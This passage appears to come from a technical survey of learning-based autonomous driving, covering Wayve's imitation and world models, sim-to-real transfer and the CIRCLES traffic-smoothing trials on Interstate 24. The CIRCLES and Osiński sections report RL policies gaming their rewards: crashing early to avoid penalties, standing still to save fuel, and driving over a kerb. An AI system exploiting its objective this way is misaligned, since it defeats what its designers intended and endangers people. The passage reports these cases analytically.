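Pretraining the vision and then freezing it clearly improved the driving. Pretraining alone was not enough, since the model that kept adjusting its vision while learning to drive did as badly as the one with no pretraining, though over only 260 metres. The ranking of the top three models is much less certain, because their rates correspond to about 23, 19 and 21 interventions, and chance could easily produce differences that small. The share of successful stops behind the pace car was 81% with motion information and 65% without it, but with about 40 attempts per model, this difference could also be due to chance.

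Wayve was most excited by the effect of more data. But Hawke and colleagues made the smaller datasets by discarding the most recent recordings. The models drove better in conditions close to those of the recording period, which had ended three months before the tests. Some of the drop in performance with smaller datasets may therefore come from using older data rather than less of it.

At best, a car went nearly 2 km without a takeover. Wayve acknowledged that this was far short of human driving, but the car was turning at junctions and stopping behind other vehicles, which the company had never tried with the Twizy.

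### Reasons for the change

Wayve did not present imitation as a replacement for RL. In its 2019 post, the company listed safety-driver interventions among the signals it could learn from, and said of demonstrations and interventions that "both approaches are required" to learn a robust policy efficiently. Hawke and colleagues also called learning from corrective interventions a vital direction for future work.

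Wayve gave practical reasons for the new method. Demonstrations are easy to collect, while field trials take a lot of time and planning. Hawke and colleagues wrote that the time and safety measures needed to let a policy drive were a major constraint. Wayve also contrasted its situation with game-playing programs, which can generate almost unlimited experience. None of these reasons was that on-road RL had failed or was too dangerous.

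*Learning to Drive from a World Model*, from the openpilot project, cites the 2018 trial and calls this kind of learning in the real world costly and impractical. Wayve's figures support this view. The three-camera model's 5.8 km of route tests yielded about 19 takeovers, whereas the human drivers had supplied 735,000 frames, each with a steering angle and speed to copy.

Press reports made the change less clear. A Forbes article described Wayve's route-following car as using both imitation and RL, but according to Wayve, the urban system learned only from demonstrations.

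### A world model trained by imitation

*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) again uses a world model, but without a reward. Its system, MILE, summarises the situation in 512 numbers. At each step, MILE first predicts these numbers from the previous state and action, then estimates them again after receiving the new camera image. Training moves the prediction closer to the second estimate and teaches the policy to copy the expert's action.

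MILE learned by imitating 32 hours of driving by an expert program. That program had learned by RL in the CARLA simulator, with access to information that a camera cannot provide. Because only the expert learned by RL, InfoQ (2022) was wrong to call MILE a reinforcement learning architecture.

In a simulated town and weather it had not trained on, MILE scored 61 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for the best earlier system and 88 for the expert. It beat the earlier system because it completed 97% of its routes, compared with 70%, although it scored lower for avoiding infractions, at 63 compared with 73. MILE could also drive on its predictions alone for up to 30% of the time without performing worse.

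It is less clear whether learning to predict improved the driving. When the researchers removed the step that matches predictions to later estimates, the driving score rose slightly to 63. A separate measure, which rewards good lane position and speed, fell by a fifth, but it varied a lot between runs. All the tests were in simulation. Hu and colleagues left open how to infer a reward from expert driving. A program would need that reward to compare plans inside the world model.

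### From training tool to test track

Wayve's later world models, the GAIA series, generate realistic video. *GAIA-1* (2023) treats driving video as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, as a language model does with text. The model had nine billion parameters and learned from 4,700 hours of London driving, according to The Decoder. Wayve proposed it as a simulator for training and validation.

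Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, extended this to five matching camera views. Engineers can set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users, as well as the car's own speed and the curve of its path. The model learns by mixing compressed real video x with random noise ε:

x_τ = τx + (1 − τ)ε

The model takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from noise to real video. To generate a scene, it starts from noise and moves in the predicted direction in small steps.

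GAIA-2 responds to the car's actions, so engineers could in principle use it to train a policy by RL if they added a reward. Russell and colleagues name training and evaluation as its uses. Wayve followed it in December 2025 with GAIA-3, which has 15 billion parameters. GAIA-3's emphasis is on testing, as the title of MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely* indicates.

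Wayve's Aniruddha Kembhavi gave the reason in a talk that month, *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels* (2025): as visible errors become rarer, road tests need more miles to yield a meaningful result. An intervention rate based on 25 takeovers has a typical error of about 20%. The best 2019 model would have produced 25 takeovers in 8 km, but a car that needs one every 1,000 km would have to drive 25,000 km to produce as many. A generated test helps only if the policy fails in it about as often as on the road. For training, how much realistic video improves a car's planning is still an open question, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

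### Wayve in 2026

On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber began offering supervised rides in electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es anywhere in London except its airports (Wayve, 2026). A licensed driver stays behind the wheel. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial. Later that month, Wayve signed a production agreement with Mercedes-Benz for driving assistance on city streets and highways. *Wayve secures Mercedes autonomous driving production deal* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the first customer cars are expected within two years.

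The system still uses one large network from sensors to planned motion. The network also produces a "safety map" that identifies safe paths, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). This differs from Mobileye's 2016 design, in which hand-written rules could override the learned policy. Wayve argues that such rules become brittle in unforeseen situations. Its customer Nissan admires the system but finds it hard to see how it reaches decisions, which is a serious drawback for anyone who has to approve it.

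RL's current role in Wayve's training is unclear. In Welsch (2026), *AI that drives change*, Wayve's engineers describe learning from fleet video and simulated data and do not mention RL. Kendall mentioned RL to Sequoia Capital only when recalling the 2018 world model. He also said that Wayve looks for situations its system handles badly and concentrates training on them, but engineers can do that with imitation, RL or both.

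Kendall described new versions of the model month by month and said a system needs safety approval before it goes on the road. Welsch reports that the car's computer comes loaded with the trained program. Both details are consistent with a frozen policy, meaning one that does not learn while the car drives. Asked about future breakthroughs, Kendall spoke of simulators rather than learning in traffic, and cited the Go program AlphaGo as proof of what a perfect simulator makes possible.

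## Simulation-trained policies on real cars and closed courses, from 2019

In 2018, Wayve moved a policy trained by imitation from an engineered simulator to a real car. From 2019, several groups did the same with policies trained by RL, and nearly all of them stopped training the policy before it drove the car. This keeps exploration off the road, but the policy must then handle a car and surroundings that differ from those in the simulator.

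### Why policies fail outside the simulator

Many policies trained in CARLA receive a perfect view from above, with every patch of ground correctly labelled, while a real car has to work out the scene from camera images that are noisy, partly blocked and limited to one direction. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) call this the observation gap in *Sim2Real-AD*. They distinguish it from the dynamics gap, which arises because a real car's wheelbase, steering ratio, tyres and delays make it respond to the same command differently from the simulated car.

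At 30 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in 0.2 seconds, so even a short steering delay matters. If the real steering takes 0.2 seconds longer to respond than the simulated steering, the policy's first correction has no immediate effect, so the policy steers further and overshoots. The car then weaves, and its errors can compound, as they do in a policy trained by imitation.

Other drivers also behave differently in simulation. They typically follow a formula or repeat recorded movements, whereas real drivers hesitate, break rules and react to the car.

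Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, write the problem as a constrained one. Let ξ stand for everything that distinguishes one environment from another, such as tyre grip. The real environment has one unknown value, ξ*, and the policy should

maximise J(π | ξ*), subject to C(π | ξ*) ≤ d

Training can measure the reward J and the cost C only for simulated values of ξ, so a policy may stay within the cost limit for all of them and still exceed it on the road.

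### More than 400 drives in a full-sized car

*Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the most thorough tests of transfer from simulation to real cars. The team, which included researchers from Volkswagen and the Polish company deepsense.ai, trained its policies in the CARLA simulator. The policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller held the speed. Their input was a small image from one front camera, a labelled version of that image, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route command such as "turn left".

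In the simulator, the policy earned rewards for following a reference path. An episode failed if the car strayed more than 5 metres from the path or hit something. Each policy trained for about 100 million frames, equivalent to 115 days of driving.

The researchers then froze ten versions and tested them at 15 to 30 km/h on nine routes totaling about 2.5 km, including turns and an overpass. Four of the routes were also in the training simulator, so those four tested the move to a real car but not to an unfamiliar road.

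The test routes had real traffic, although the simulator contained no moving vehicles or pedestrians. The safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky, and the team measured the share of the distance that the car drove by itself. These takeovers protected other people, but the measure therefore combines steering mistakes with encounters that the policy had not been trained to handle.

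The basic version drove well. But among the policies that could drive decently, simulator scores predicted road performance poorly, and the road results were noisy. Osiński and colleagues found a somewhat better predictor by comparing each policy's steering with recordings of a human driving the same routes. Policies that steered more like the human tended to drive further without help. The evidence for this was statistically weak, and Bewley and colleagues' work at Wayve gives another reason for caution, because driving straight ahead had the lowest average steering error in their test.

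One failure came from a badly drawn reference path, not from the gap between simulator and road. The path consisted of straight lines between checkpoints, and on one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that a line crossed the kerb. The policy learned to drive over the kerb because the reward was faulty. It was frozen after training, so the real car did the same, and the team noticed the error only then.

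### Varying the simulator at random

*Domain randomisation* changes the simulator continually during training so that a policy can't rely on details such as one shade of asphalt. Osiński and colleagues used ten kinds of weather and two levels of image quality. They also varied the brightness, added noise and blur, and blanked out parts of the image. A version trained with one kind of weather, low image quality and none of these alterations learned faster in the simulator but was the worst of the ten versions on the road.

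Randomising the car's response worked less well. At the start of each episode, the program drew a new target speed, steering strength, steering offset and delay, along with noise in the car's measurements. Both policies trained this way drove poorly in the real car. The researchers suspected that their random ranges did not match the real car, or that the larger networks had overfitted.

Han and Feng prove a more basic limit. Suppose a dry road and an icy road look the same to a policy. Braking early is better by δ on the icy road, and braking late is better by δ on the dry one. If the policy brakes early with probability q, its expected loss is (1 − q)δ on the icy road and qδ on the dry one. These losses add up to δ, so at least one must be δ/2 or more, however long the policy trains.

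A policy with memory could overcome this limit by inferring the conditions from how the car has just responded. Osiński and colleagues tried a network with memory, but it did slightly worse than the one without. Han and Feng's method explicitly estimates the conditions from recent driving and adjusts how cautiously the policy drives as the estimate improves.

Randomisation also covers only the features that engineers think to vary. Early on, the Volkswagen team used two CARLA towns in which all road markings were double lines. The resulting policies did not respond to single lines in real footage. Varying the simulated rain would not have corrected this, so the engineers had to build new maps.

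### Simplifying what the policy sees

Another remedy is to give the policy a picture that looks much the same in both worlds. Osiński and colleagues used *semantic segmentation*, which labels every pixel by what it shows:

1. A separate network learns to label pictures, using simulated images and real images that people have labelled.
2. The program reduces its labels to three: road, road marking and everything else.
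3. The policy trains in the simulator with these labelled pictures.
4. In the car, the labelling network processes each camera image and passes the result to the policy.

A version that received only the labelled picture drove slightly worse than the basic version, which also received the original image. Three labels are enough for steering along a clear road, but they don't distinguish a child from a rubbish bin.

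A simulator's labels are perfect, but a real car relies on a network that estimates them and makes mistakes. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Driving Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way to reduce this difference. The engineers found that their labelling network made errors mostly along the edges of the road, and they added similar errors to the simulator's labels.

Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg*, used no real images for training. They trained a network to turn randomised simulator images into labels and distances, then applied it to real images for off-road driving. The driving policy learned by RL in simulation and did not learn further in the vehicle. Huang and colleagues labelled the front camera's image and projected the road's pixels onto a flat map seen from above. The projection needs no training, but it assumes that each point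 lies on the road surface, so it distorts anything that stands upright.

### Matching the car's response

Engineers can also measure the real car and copy its behaviour into the simulator. Osiński and colleagues measured the maximum steering angle and the steering delay. The 2024 project reproduced the car's own controller in the simulator, so the same software followed the policy's planned path there and on the real car.

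A policy can also leave the details of steering to that controller. In one of Osiński and colleagues' versions, the policy chose the next point for the car to reach, and the controller steered towards it. The researchers allowed only points that both the simulated and the real controllers could reach. Huang and colleagues converted the policy's output into physical quantities that any vehicle can follow. Calibration for a new vehicle takes about 30 minutes.

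*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a frozen policy that drives a virtual car while a separate method keeps a real car closely aligned with it, so the policy does not have to account for wear on the real tyres. But no controller can make a car follow a path that needs more grip than the road provides, and the researchers left higher speeds and off-road driving to future work.

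### Rebuilding a recorded road

Instead of making artificial pictures more varied, Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, started from real ones. Their simulator, VISTA, developed at MIT, lets a virtual car depart from the path of a recorded human drive:

1. The policy receives a picture and chooses a curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the turning radius.
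2. Over a time Δt at speed v, the car's heading changes by Δθ = vκΔt. It moves forward by sin(Δθ)/κ and sideways by (1 − cos Δθ)/κ.
3. VISTA compares the car's new position with the human's and selects the nearest recorded picture.
4. A neural network estimates how far away each point in that picture is. VISTA uses these distances to redraw the scene from the virtual car's position.

At 20 km/h and 15 frames a second, a car on a turn of 20-metre radius changes heading by about one degree per frame. VISTA can redraw the view for a car up to 1.5 metres from the human driver's path and turned by up to 15 degrees, so it can simulate recoveries that human recordings lack.

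The policy earned a reward of 1 for each decision until it strayed more than a metre sideways from the human's path. On average, it needed 1.5 million training iterations before it could drive 10 km in the simulator without straying that far. Training required about an hour of recordings for each type of road or weather.

The frozen policy then steered a Toyota Prius at a constant 20 km/h on a test track with more than 3 km of rural road, which had strong shadows and no clear edges. None of the training recordings came from this track. Amini and colleagues trained each method three times and tested every policy on every road, which is better evidence than the best run Wayve reported in 2018.

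VISTA's policies needed no interventions in more than 10 km. A policy trained on randomised CARLA images needed one every 220 metres, and one trained on a mixture of CARLA and real images needed one every 700 metres. The VISTA test was too short to show how rarely its policies would need an intervention, since a policy that needed one every 3.3 km on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 10 km without any.

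The researchers also started the car off-centre or at an angle at 15 places and gave it five seconds to return to the middle of its lane. VISTA's policies recovered more than twice as often as the next best method, which imitated real human driving. Such starts would be reckless on a public road, but on the track the researchers could use them to test how well the car recovers from a mistake.

It is hard to say how much of the advantage came from RL. The competing policies all learned by imitation and none trained in VISTA, so both the learning method and the training images differed. The comparison also does not show how the RL policy would handle traffic, because VISTA could not make other road users react to the virtual car.

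Recordings can supply traffic as well as scenery. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, analysed 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Chinese cities and rebuilt representative cases in CARLA. If a simulated cyclist only repeats the recorded movement, the policy may learn to respond to that one path, but if the cyclist reacts freely from the start, the dangerous behaviour may never occur. The researchers therefore replayed the behaviour in some episodes before letting the cyclist react, and in others let the cyclist react from the moment the behaviour would have begun. They evaluated the improved policy on these rebuilt cases, not in a robotaxi. Generated worlds later made such scenes far more realistic.

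### Falling back on a conventional planner

However good the simulator is, a policy trained in it will sometimes meet situations that its training did not cover. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a rule-based policy normally drives, and the learned policy takes over only if the rule-based one seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned one is high.

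Zhou and colleagues describe a confidence test that compares the value of the learned policy's action with that of a baseline policy. The test relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of n independent results has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the spread of individual results.

Suppose that in one kind of merge the rule-based policy scores 5 on average and the learned policy scores 6, with a standard deviation of 4. After 16 merges, the typical error in the learned policy's average is 1, as large as its advantage, so the rule-based policy should keep control. After 400 merges, the error is down to 0.2, and the advantage is convincing.

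If the 400 merges were simulated, the estimate can be precise and still wrong for real roads. When confidence in the learned policy is low, the fallback returns control to a rule-based policy that is already performing poorly, so at best the car is about as safe as it was without RL.

The same group at Tsinghua University later tested the idea on the road. Ukranews' *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self driving safety* quotes Cao as saying that performance in simulations and road tests kept improving as mileage and data grew. Team leader Yang Diange said that vehicles at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics had used the technology. The policy was evidently updated over time, but the quotations don't make clear whether it changed during a drive or only between drives. They also give no distances or takeover rates, so they are weak evidence of how much it improved.

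Ford researchers tried a simpler safeguard in simulated motorway traffic. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a safety wrapper that accepts a manoeuvre only if

gap − (minimum time × closing speed) > minimum gap

Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 5 metres per second. Over the minimum time of 3 seconds, the gap would shrink to 5 metres, which is below the minimum of 10, so the wrapper rejects the manoeuvre and may brake instead. Nageshrao and colleagues note that engineers generally freeze a policy after training. They propose collecting the rejected actions from many vehicles and using them to retrain the policy.

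### Full-sized vehicles in 2026

*MILER* (2026) trained one policy in simulation for a billion steps, which took 68 hours on one graphics processor. The policy then drove two real vehicles, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, without further training. The paper reports comparable results for both.

Training used only the lighter vehicle's wheelbase. The heavier vehicle's wheelbase is 10% longer, so its path curves about 9% less at the same front-wheel angle. The policy worked despite the differences in wheelbase and weight, which suggests that a policy can tolerate moderate errors in the vehicle model without further training.

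Huang and colleagues tested a frozen policy on more varied tasks, using a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. The policy had learned in CARLA, partly from rewards based on an AI model that compares images with written descriptions. The van followed another vehicle, avoided obstacles and dealt with a stop sign. The team presents this as a proof of concept. The three prepared scenarios show that the conversion of pictures and commands works, but they don't test most of what happens at a junction.

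*DriveZero* (2026) goes furthest into ordinary traffic. Its RL policy trained in simulated scenes built from the developers' driving logs, with copies of the policy controlling other vehicles. The scenes took starting positions and destinations from the logs, but the policy did not learn by imitating the human drivers. The training data included the mistakes of a real car's perception system, as in the 2024 project with damaged labels.

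The developers put the trained policy on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. They don't describe any learning on the vehicles, so the policy appears to have been frozen. The crowded road is a much harder setting than VISTA's empty track, but a demonstration can't show how often a person would have to step in.

### Crashes in a model city

Small vehicles let researchers see what happens when a policy fails. Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, used a 1:25 scale city at the University of Delaware. Two groups of model cars, each led by a car running a frozen RL policy, approached a roundabout. The aim was to smooth mixed traffic, which was also the aim later on Interstate 24. The policy had learned to slow one group so that the other could enter with less waiting.

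The researchers disturbed the policy during training with random noise and with an *adversary*, a second network that could slightly alter what the policy observed or commanded and earned rewards when the policy did badly.

| Disturbance in training | Mean travel time | Trials | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL cars | 23.6 s | 47 | 0 |
| RL, no disturbance | 22.8 s | 32 | 0 |
| Random noise in observations | 23.0 s | 18 | 0 |
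| Random noise in commands | 23.1 s | 37 | 0 |
| Random noise in both | 25.8 s | 26 | 0 |
| Adversary alters observations | 21.4 s | 26 | 10 |
| Adversary alters commands | 22.1 s | 23 | 0 |
| Adversary alters both | 22.1 s | 29 | 0 |

Random noise did not help here. The fastest policy accelerated hard and caused all ten crashes, which could have killed people on a real roundabout. Its reward penalized stopping, crawling, jerky driving and speeding, but had no separate penalty for collisions.

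The model city also made the transfer easier. Motion-capture cameras measured each car's position, so the policy did not have to interpret a street scene. The other cars followed the same formula as the simulated drivers, which removed the uncertainty about human behaviour. The trial therefore mainly tested timing and vehicle response.

*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether a policy trained only on simulated images can handle real ones, using small Duckiebot robots on miniature roads. With no further training, the policy followed lanes and avoided obstacles. It outperformed the policy used to guide it during training, which had itself learned with ordinary randomisation. The robots are slow enough that collisions are harmless, but success with them is little evidence that a policy can handle a real car's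 braking distances or tyre grip.

### Learning on the track

Sliding tyres are especially hard to simulate. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a robotic race car whose simulator modelled drifting inaccurately. The policy trained in simulation overshot its goal. The researchers let the policy keep learning on the real vehicle, and after 20 trials it reached the goal faster and more precisely.

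In *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a simulation-trained policy on a full-sized race car on an oval course. The researchers, from the Toyota Research Institute and the University of California San Diego, first trained a world model on drives from a simple physics simulator and a realistic racing game. On the course, the car used the world model to compare possible sequences of actions. The policy kept learning there, so this was trial and error on a real car, though away from public roads.

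After each run, the program trained on a mixture of simulated and real data, and the simulated share fell from 100% to 50% during the trial. The real data corrected the simulator's errors, and the simulated data preserved what the program had learned about situations the real car had not yet encountered.

Early in the trial, the world model could be badly wrong about the real car, so the program kept several estimates of each action's value and subtracted a penalty when they disagreed. For example, if the penalty is one point per unit of spread, a plan with an average estimated value of 50 and a spread of 2 scores 48, while one with an average of 53 and a spread of 8 scores 45. The car takes the first plan because its higher score reflects more predictable results. Wayve's 2018 program added random swerves to gain experience, whereas this one avoided actions with uncertain results.

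The car could complete the oval task after less than an hour of driving. Remonda and colleagues call this the first such adaptation of a simulation-trained world model on a full-sized race car. It is also the strongest recent evidence that on-road learning can be quick when most of the training has already happened in simulation.

Remonda and colleagues also cite an alternative for drifting, in which Djeumou and colleagues fitted a neural model of a car's motion to real driving data, trained an RL policy inside that model and then ran it on the car without further learning. Both methods use real driving data to correct the simulator, but Djeumou's team collected the data before training the policy, so the policy never had to explore on the car.

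An oval track keeps pedestrians and oncoming traffic away from a car that is still learning, and it allows speeds at which tire grip matters. But it has no junctions or unpredictable road users, so a program that learns to handle a sliding car there gets no practice judging whether a cyclist is about to turn.

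## One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, about a hundred cars with modified cruise control joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In most of them, a policy that had been trained by RL and was no longer learning set the speed while a person steered. The researchers hoped the cars would smooth the traffic behind them and save fuel for thousands of other drivers. Their project, CIRCLES, had tested the idea with four cars the year before.

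### How one car can calm a traffic wave

Dense traffic can stop and start even without an accident or roadworks. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts late and slows a little more, and the disturbance grows as it travels back along the line. If each driver amplifies the drop in speed by 5%, a drop of 1 metre per second becomes 2.7 after 20 cars and 10 after 47, enough to halt traffic moving at 10 metres per second. The cars then burn extra fuel getting back up to speed.

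A car can absorb such a wave if it has enough room in front. When the speed of the vehicle ahead swings between 2 and 8 metres per second every 15 seconds, the gap in front of a car holding a steady 5 metres per second grows and shrinks by about 14 metres, and the drivers behind that car have no wave to react to. If each swing lasts a minute, the gap changes by 57 metres, and other drivers may move into a space that long.

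*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments with 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. Stop-and-go waves formed spontaneously among the human drivers, and a single controlled car could remove them. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports that the standard deviation of the cars' speeds fell by between 50% and 81% in three experiments. The number of cars passing per hour rose by 14% and 10% in two of them and fell by 2.5% in the third.

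These experiments did not need RL. They also had only one lane, so nobody could cut in front of the controlled car.

### Training behind recorded drives

For the pilot described in *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues recorded 60 westbound drives on a 14.5-kilometre stretch of the interstate, totalling 772 km and 8.8 hours. They then built a one-lane simulator in which the first car repeats one of these drives, the RL car follows it, and a line of simulated human drivers follows the RL car.

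The simulated human drivers follow a standard formula for responding to their speed, their gap and the car ahead. The researchers chose its settings so that waves would grow at speeds below 18 metres per second (65 km/h). With more stable settings, the waves would have died out by themselves, and the policy would have had nothing to learn.

The policy's inputs are the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every tenth of a second it outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. The team trained it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The critic, used only in training, also receives the distance covered, the fuel burned and the time elapsed, which make its estimates less erratic.

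The reward at each step is

r = 1 − c₀E − c₁a² − c₂P

E is the controlled car's fuel consumption in gallons per hour, and a is its acceleration. P is 1 if the gap is below 7 metres, above 120 metres or less than one second of travel, and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose the coefficients c₀ = 1, c₁ = 0.002 and c₂ = 2 by informal trial.

### Why the thriftiest car stands still

Without P, the policy that burns the least fuel is to stop on the highway. Suppose the car burns 0.8 gallons an hour at a steady 30 mph (48 km/h) and 0.2 while idling. Driving then earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 per step, while stopping earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

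With P, the reward for standing still soon turns negative. If the car stops 30 metres behind a leader that drives on at 30 mph, the gap passes 120 metres in about seven seconds. From then on, the reward for each step is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2.

The underlying problem is that the reward measures fuel per hour, while the researchers wanted to save fuel per mile. Miles per gallon are known only at the end of a drive, and RL struggles with such infrequent rewards. Lichtlé and colleagues point out that over a fixed distance, minimizing fuel also maximizes miles per gallon. But their training episodes lasted a fixed 100 seconds, so a car could save fuel by standing still. The gap penalty mostly prevents this, because a car that stays between 7 and 120 metres behind the car ahead has to travel nearly as far as that car does.

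CIRCLES ran into other exploits while developing the policy for the 100-car test. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) reports that the first version crashed in simulation to avoid penalties. Its reward only deducted points for fuel use and acceleration, and a crash ended the episode. If each step deducts 0.8 points, crashing after 50 steps loses 40 points, while completing 1,000 steps loses 800.

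The second version of the reward added 1 per step and a penalty for bad gaps, but the simulated cars still crashed. The third version also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind, and training used longer episodes. The crashes and stopping disappeared, but the policy kept the largest gap allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for the size of the gap.

It is unclear how much counting the other cars' fuel in the reward helped. In *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, the first account of the pilot, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022) had found that rewarding only the controlled car's own fuel savings worked better.

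### Fuel savings in the simulator

The pilot policy cut simulated fuel use by 16% for the controlled car and by 10% on average for the whole line, compared with the same line when the formula that simulates human driving controlled that car. Most of the savings came at speeds below 18 metres per second, where the simulated drivers amplify waves.

In the 2022 paper, the researchers trained on all the recorded drives and kept none for testing. They argued later that a small network with three inputs was unlikely to memorise the drives. That is plausible, but the savings also depend on simulated following cars whose settings make traffic waves grow, and on a road where nobody changes lanes. Lichtlé and colleagues expected smaller savings in real traffic.

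### A fault at large gaps

As training went on, the policy learned to stay within 120 metres of the vehicle ahead, so it stopped encountering larger gaps and gradually lost the ability to handle them. At high speed with gaps above 150 metres, it slowed slightly, which widened the gap further.

Such gaps can open suddenly on a real road when the car ahead changes lanes. The radar also reported a gap of 250 metres whenever it detected no vehicle, for example on a sharp bend. The researchers therefore blended the policy's command π(s) with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared, using a weight c that depends on the gap h in metres:

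c = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 120)/10))

a = (1 − c) π(s) + 0.75c

At 150 metres, c is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. If the policy commands gentle braking of −0.2, the blended command is 0.05 × (−0.2) + 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.70, and the car speeds up to close the gap. At 50 metres, c is below 0.001, so the policy's command is almost unchanged.

The fix is also risky, because if the radar loses a car 40 metres ahead on a bend, the program treats the road as clear and accelerates. In three seconds the following car would gain 2.3 metres per second and come 3.4 metres closer to a leader travelling at constant speed, which leaves an attentive driver time to brake. The team also capped the speed at 35 metres per second (126 km/h) and added a filter that brakes when a collision could be less than 6.5 seconds away.

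Lost radar signals affect hand-written controllers as well as learned policies. Hayat and colleagues had this problem several times with a hand-written one. They kept the last measured gap in memory and increased it gradually until the signal returned.

### FollowerStopper and the staged tests

The resulting command went through a safety wrapper called FollowerStopper, a hand-written rule that had already damped waves on the circular track. It passes on the desired speed when the gap is large, reduces it when the gap is small, and commands a stop when the gap is very small. Three thresholds separate these regions:

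threshold = base distance + (closing speed)² / (2d)

Jang and colleagues list standard settings of 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres for the base distances and 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres per second squared for d. If the car is moving at its target speed of 15 metres per second behind a vehicle moving at 10, the thresholds are 12.8, 17.8 and 31 metres.

| Gap | Speed FollowerStopper commands |
|---|---|
| Above 31 m | 15 m/s |
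| 25 m | 12.7 m/s |
| 15 m | 4.4 m/s |
| Below 12.8 m | 0 m/s |

When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the thresholds shrink, and with the standard settings FollowerStopper does not change the command until the gap is below 6 metres. A car at 30 metres per second covers that distance in a fifth of a second, so FollowerStopper depends on detecting the leader's braking promptly. The pilot modified these settings so that FollowerStopper would override the policy less often.

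Jang and colleagues used a more cautious rule in simulation for another version of the policy. The rule calculates the time to collision using an inflated value for the car's own speed, so at 30 metres per second the car brakes if the gap falls below 30 metres, even when the car ahead is moving just as fast.

Before the pilot policy drove in heavy traffic, it went through a series of tests:

1. In a robotics simulator with different vehicle dynamics, the policy followed a car that repeatedly started and stopped.
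2. A real car followed an imaginary "ghost" vehicle, so a serious error would end in a virtual collision.
3. On a fast road with little traffic, a passenger read the policy's desired speed aloud and the driver tried to match it. The driver could ignore any unsafe instruction.
4. The policy controlled the car's speed itself, still in light traffic.

The 2022 paper said that FollowerStopper allowed "total avoidance of a collision with the lead vehicle". The later paper is more careful, acknowledging that safety is hard to guarantee fully on a real road and that the researchers told drivers to switch the system off whenever they had any doubt about it. That instruction was sensible because FollowerStopper relied on the same speed and distance measurements as the policy, so it could not correct an error in the radar's measurement of the gap. As in Wayve's trial, the driver was the final safeguard,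 but here takeovers were not used to train the policy.

### Four cars in traffic

On 6 August 2021, four Toyota RAV4s ran the policy on the interstate in three morning tests. They drove in a line of eleven vehicles, with two human-driven cars in front, human-driven cars between the RAV4s and two more at the back. Police helped the line join the highway together, and other traffic then moved in and out of it.

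The tests ran safely, and the RAV4s behaved much as the simulator had predicted. Both the real and simulated cars kept a gap of roughly three seconds, except around lane changes. This is good evidence that the policy transferred to a real car.

The evidence for fuel savings is weaker because the team could not measure them on the road. Instead, the researchers replayed the recorded traffic in the simulator, where the policy was 8% more fuel-efficient than the simulated human driver, with small additional gains for the cars behind. Congestion was light that day, so the savings might have been larger in heavier traffic.

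### A central planner and a learned cruise control

The 100-car test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022. In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the mathematician Benjamin Seibold said the cars would not eliminate congestion, but he expected steadier driving and much lower fuel use. The researchers published their main papers on the test in the February 2025 issue of *IEEE Control Systems*.

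*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a system with two layers. A central server, the *speed planner*, used traffic data to calculate target speeds and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car then determined how the car drove. Some controllers used RL, while others used explicit formulas or *model predictive control*, which repeatedly uses a model of the traffic to calculate the best actions for the near future.

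The planner's commercial traffic feed was about three minutes old and averaged speeds across all lanes in segments of 500 to 800 metres. A car at 10 metres per second travels 1.8 km in three minutes, so the feed could show where traffic was slow but not the wave directly ahead. The planner also used data from the test cars.

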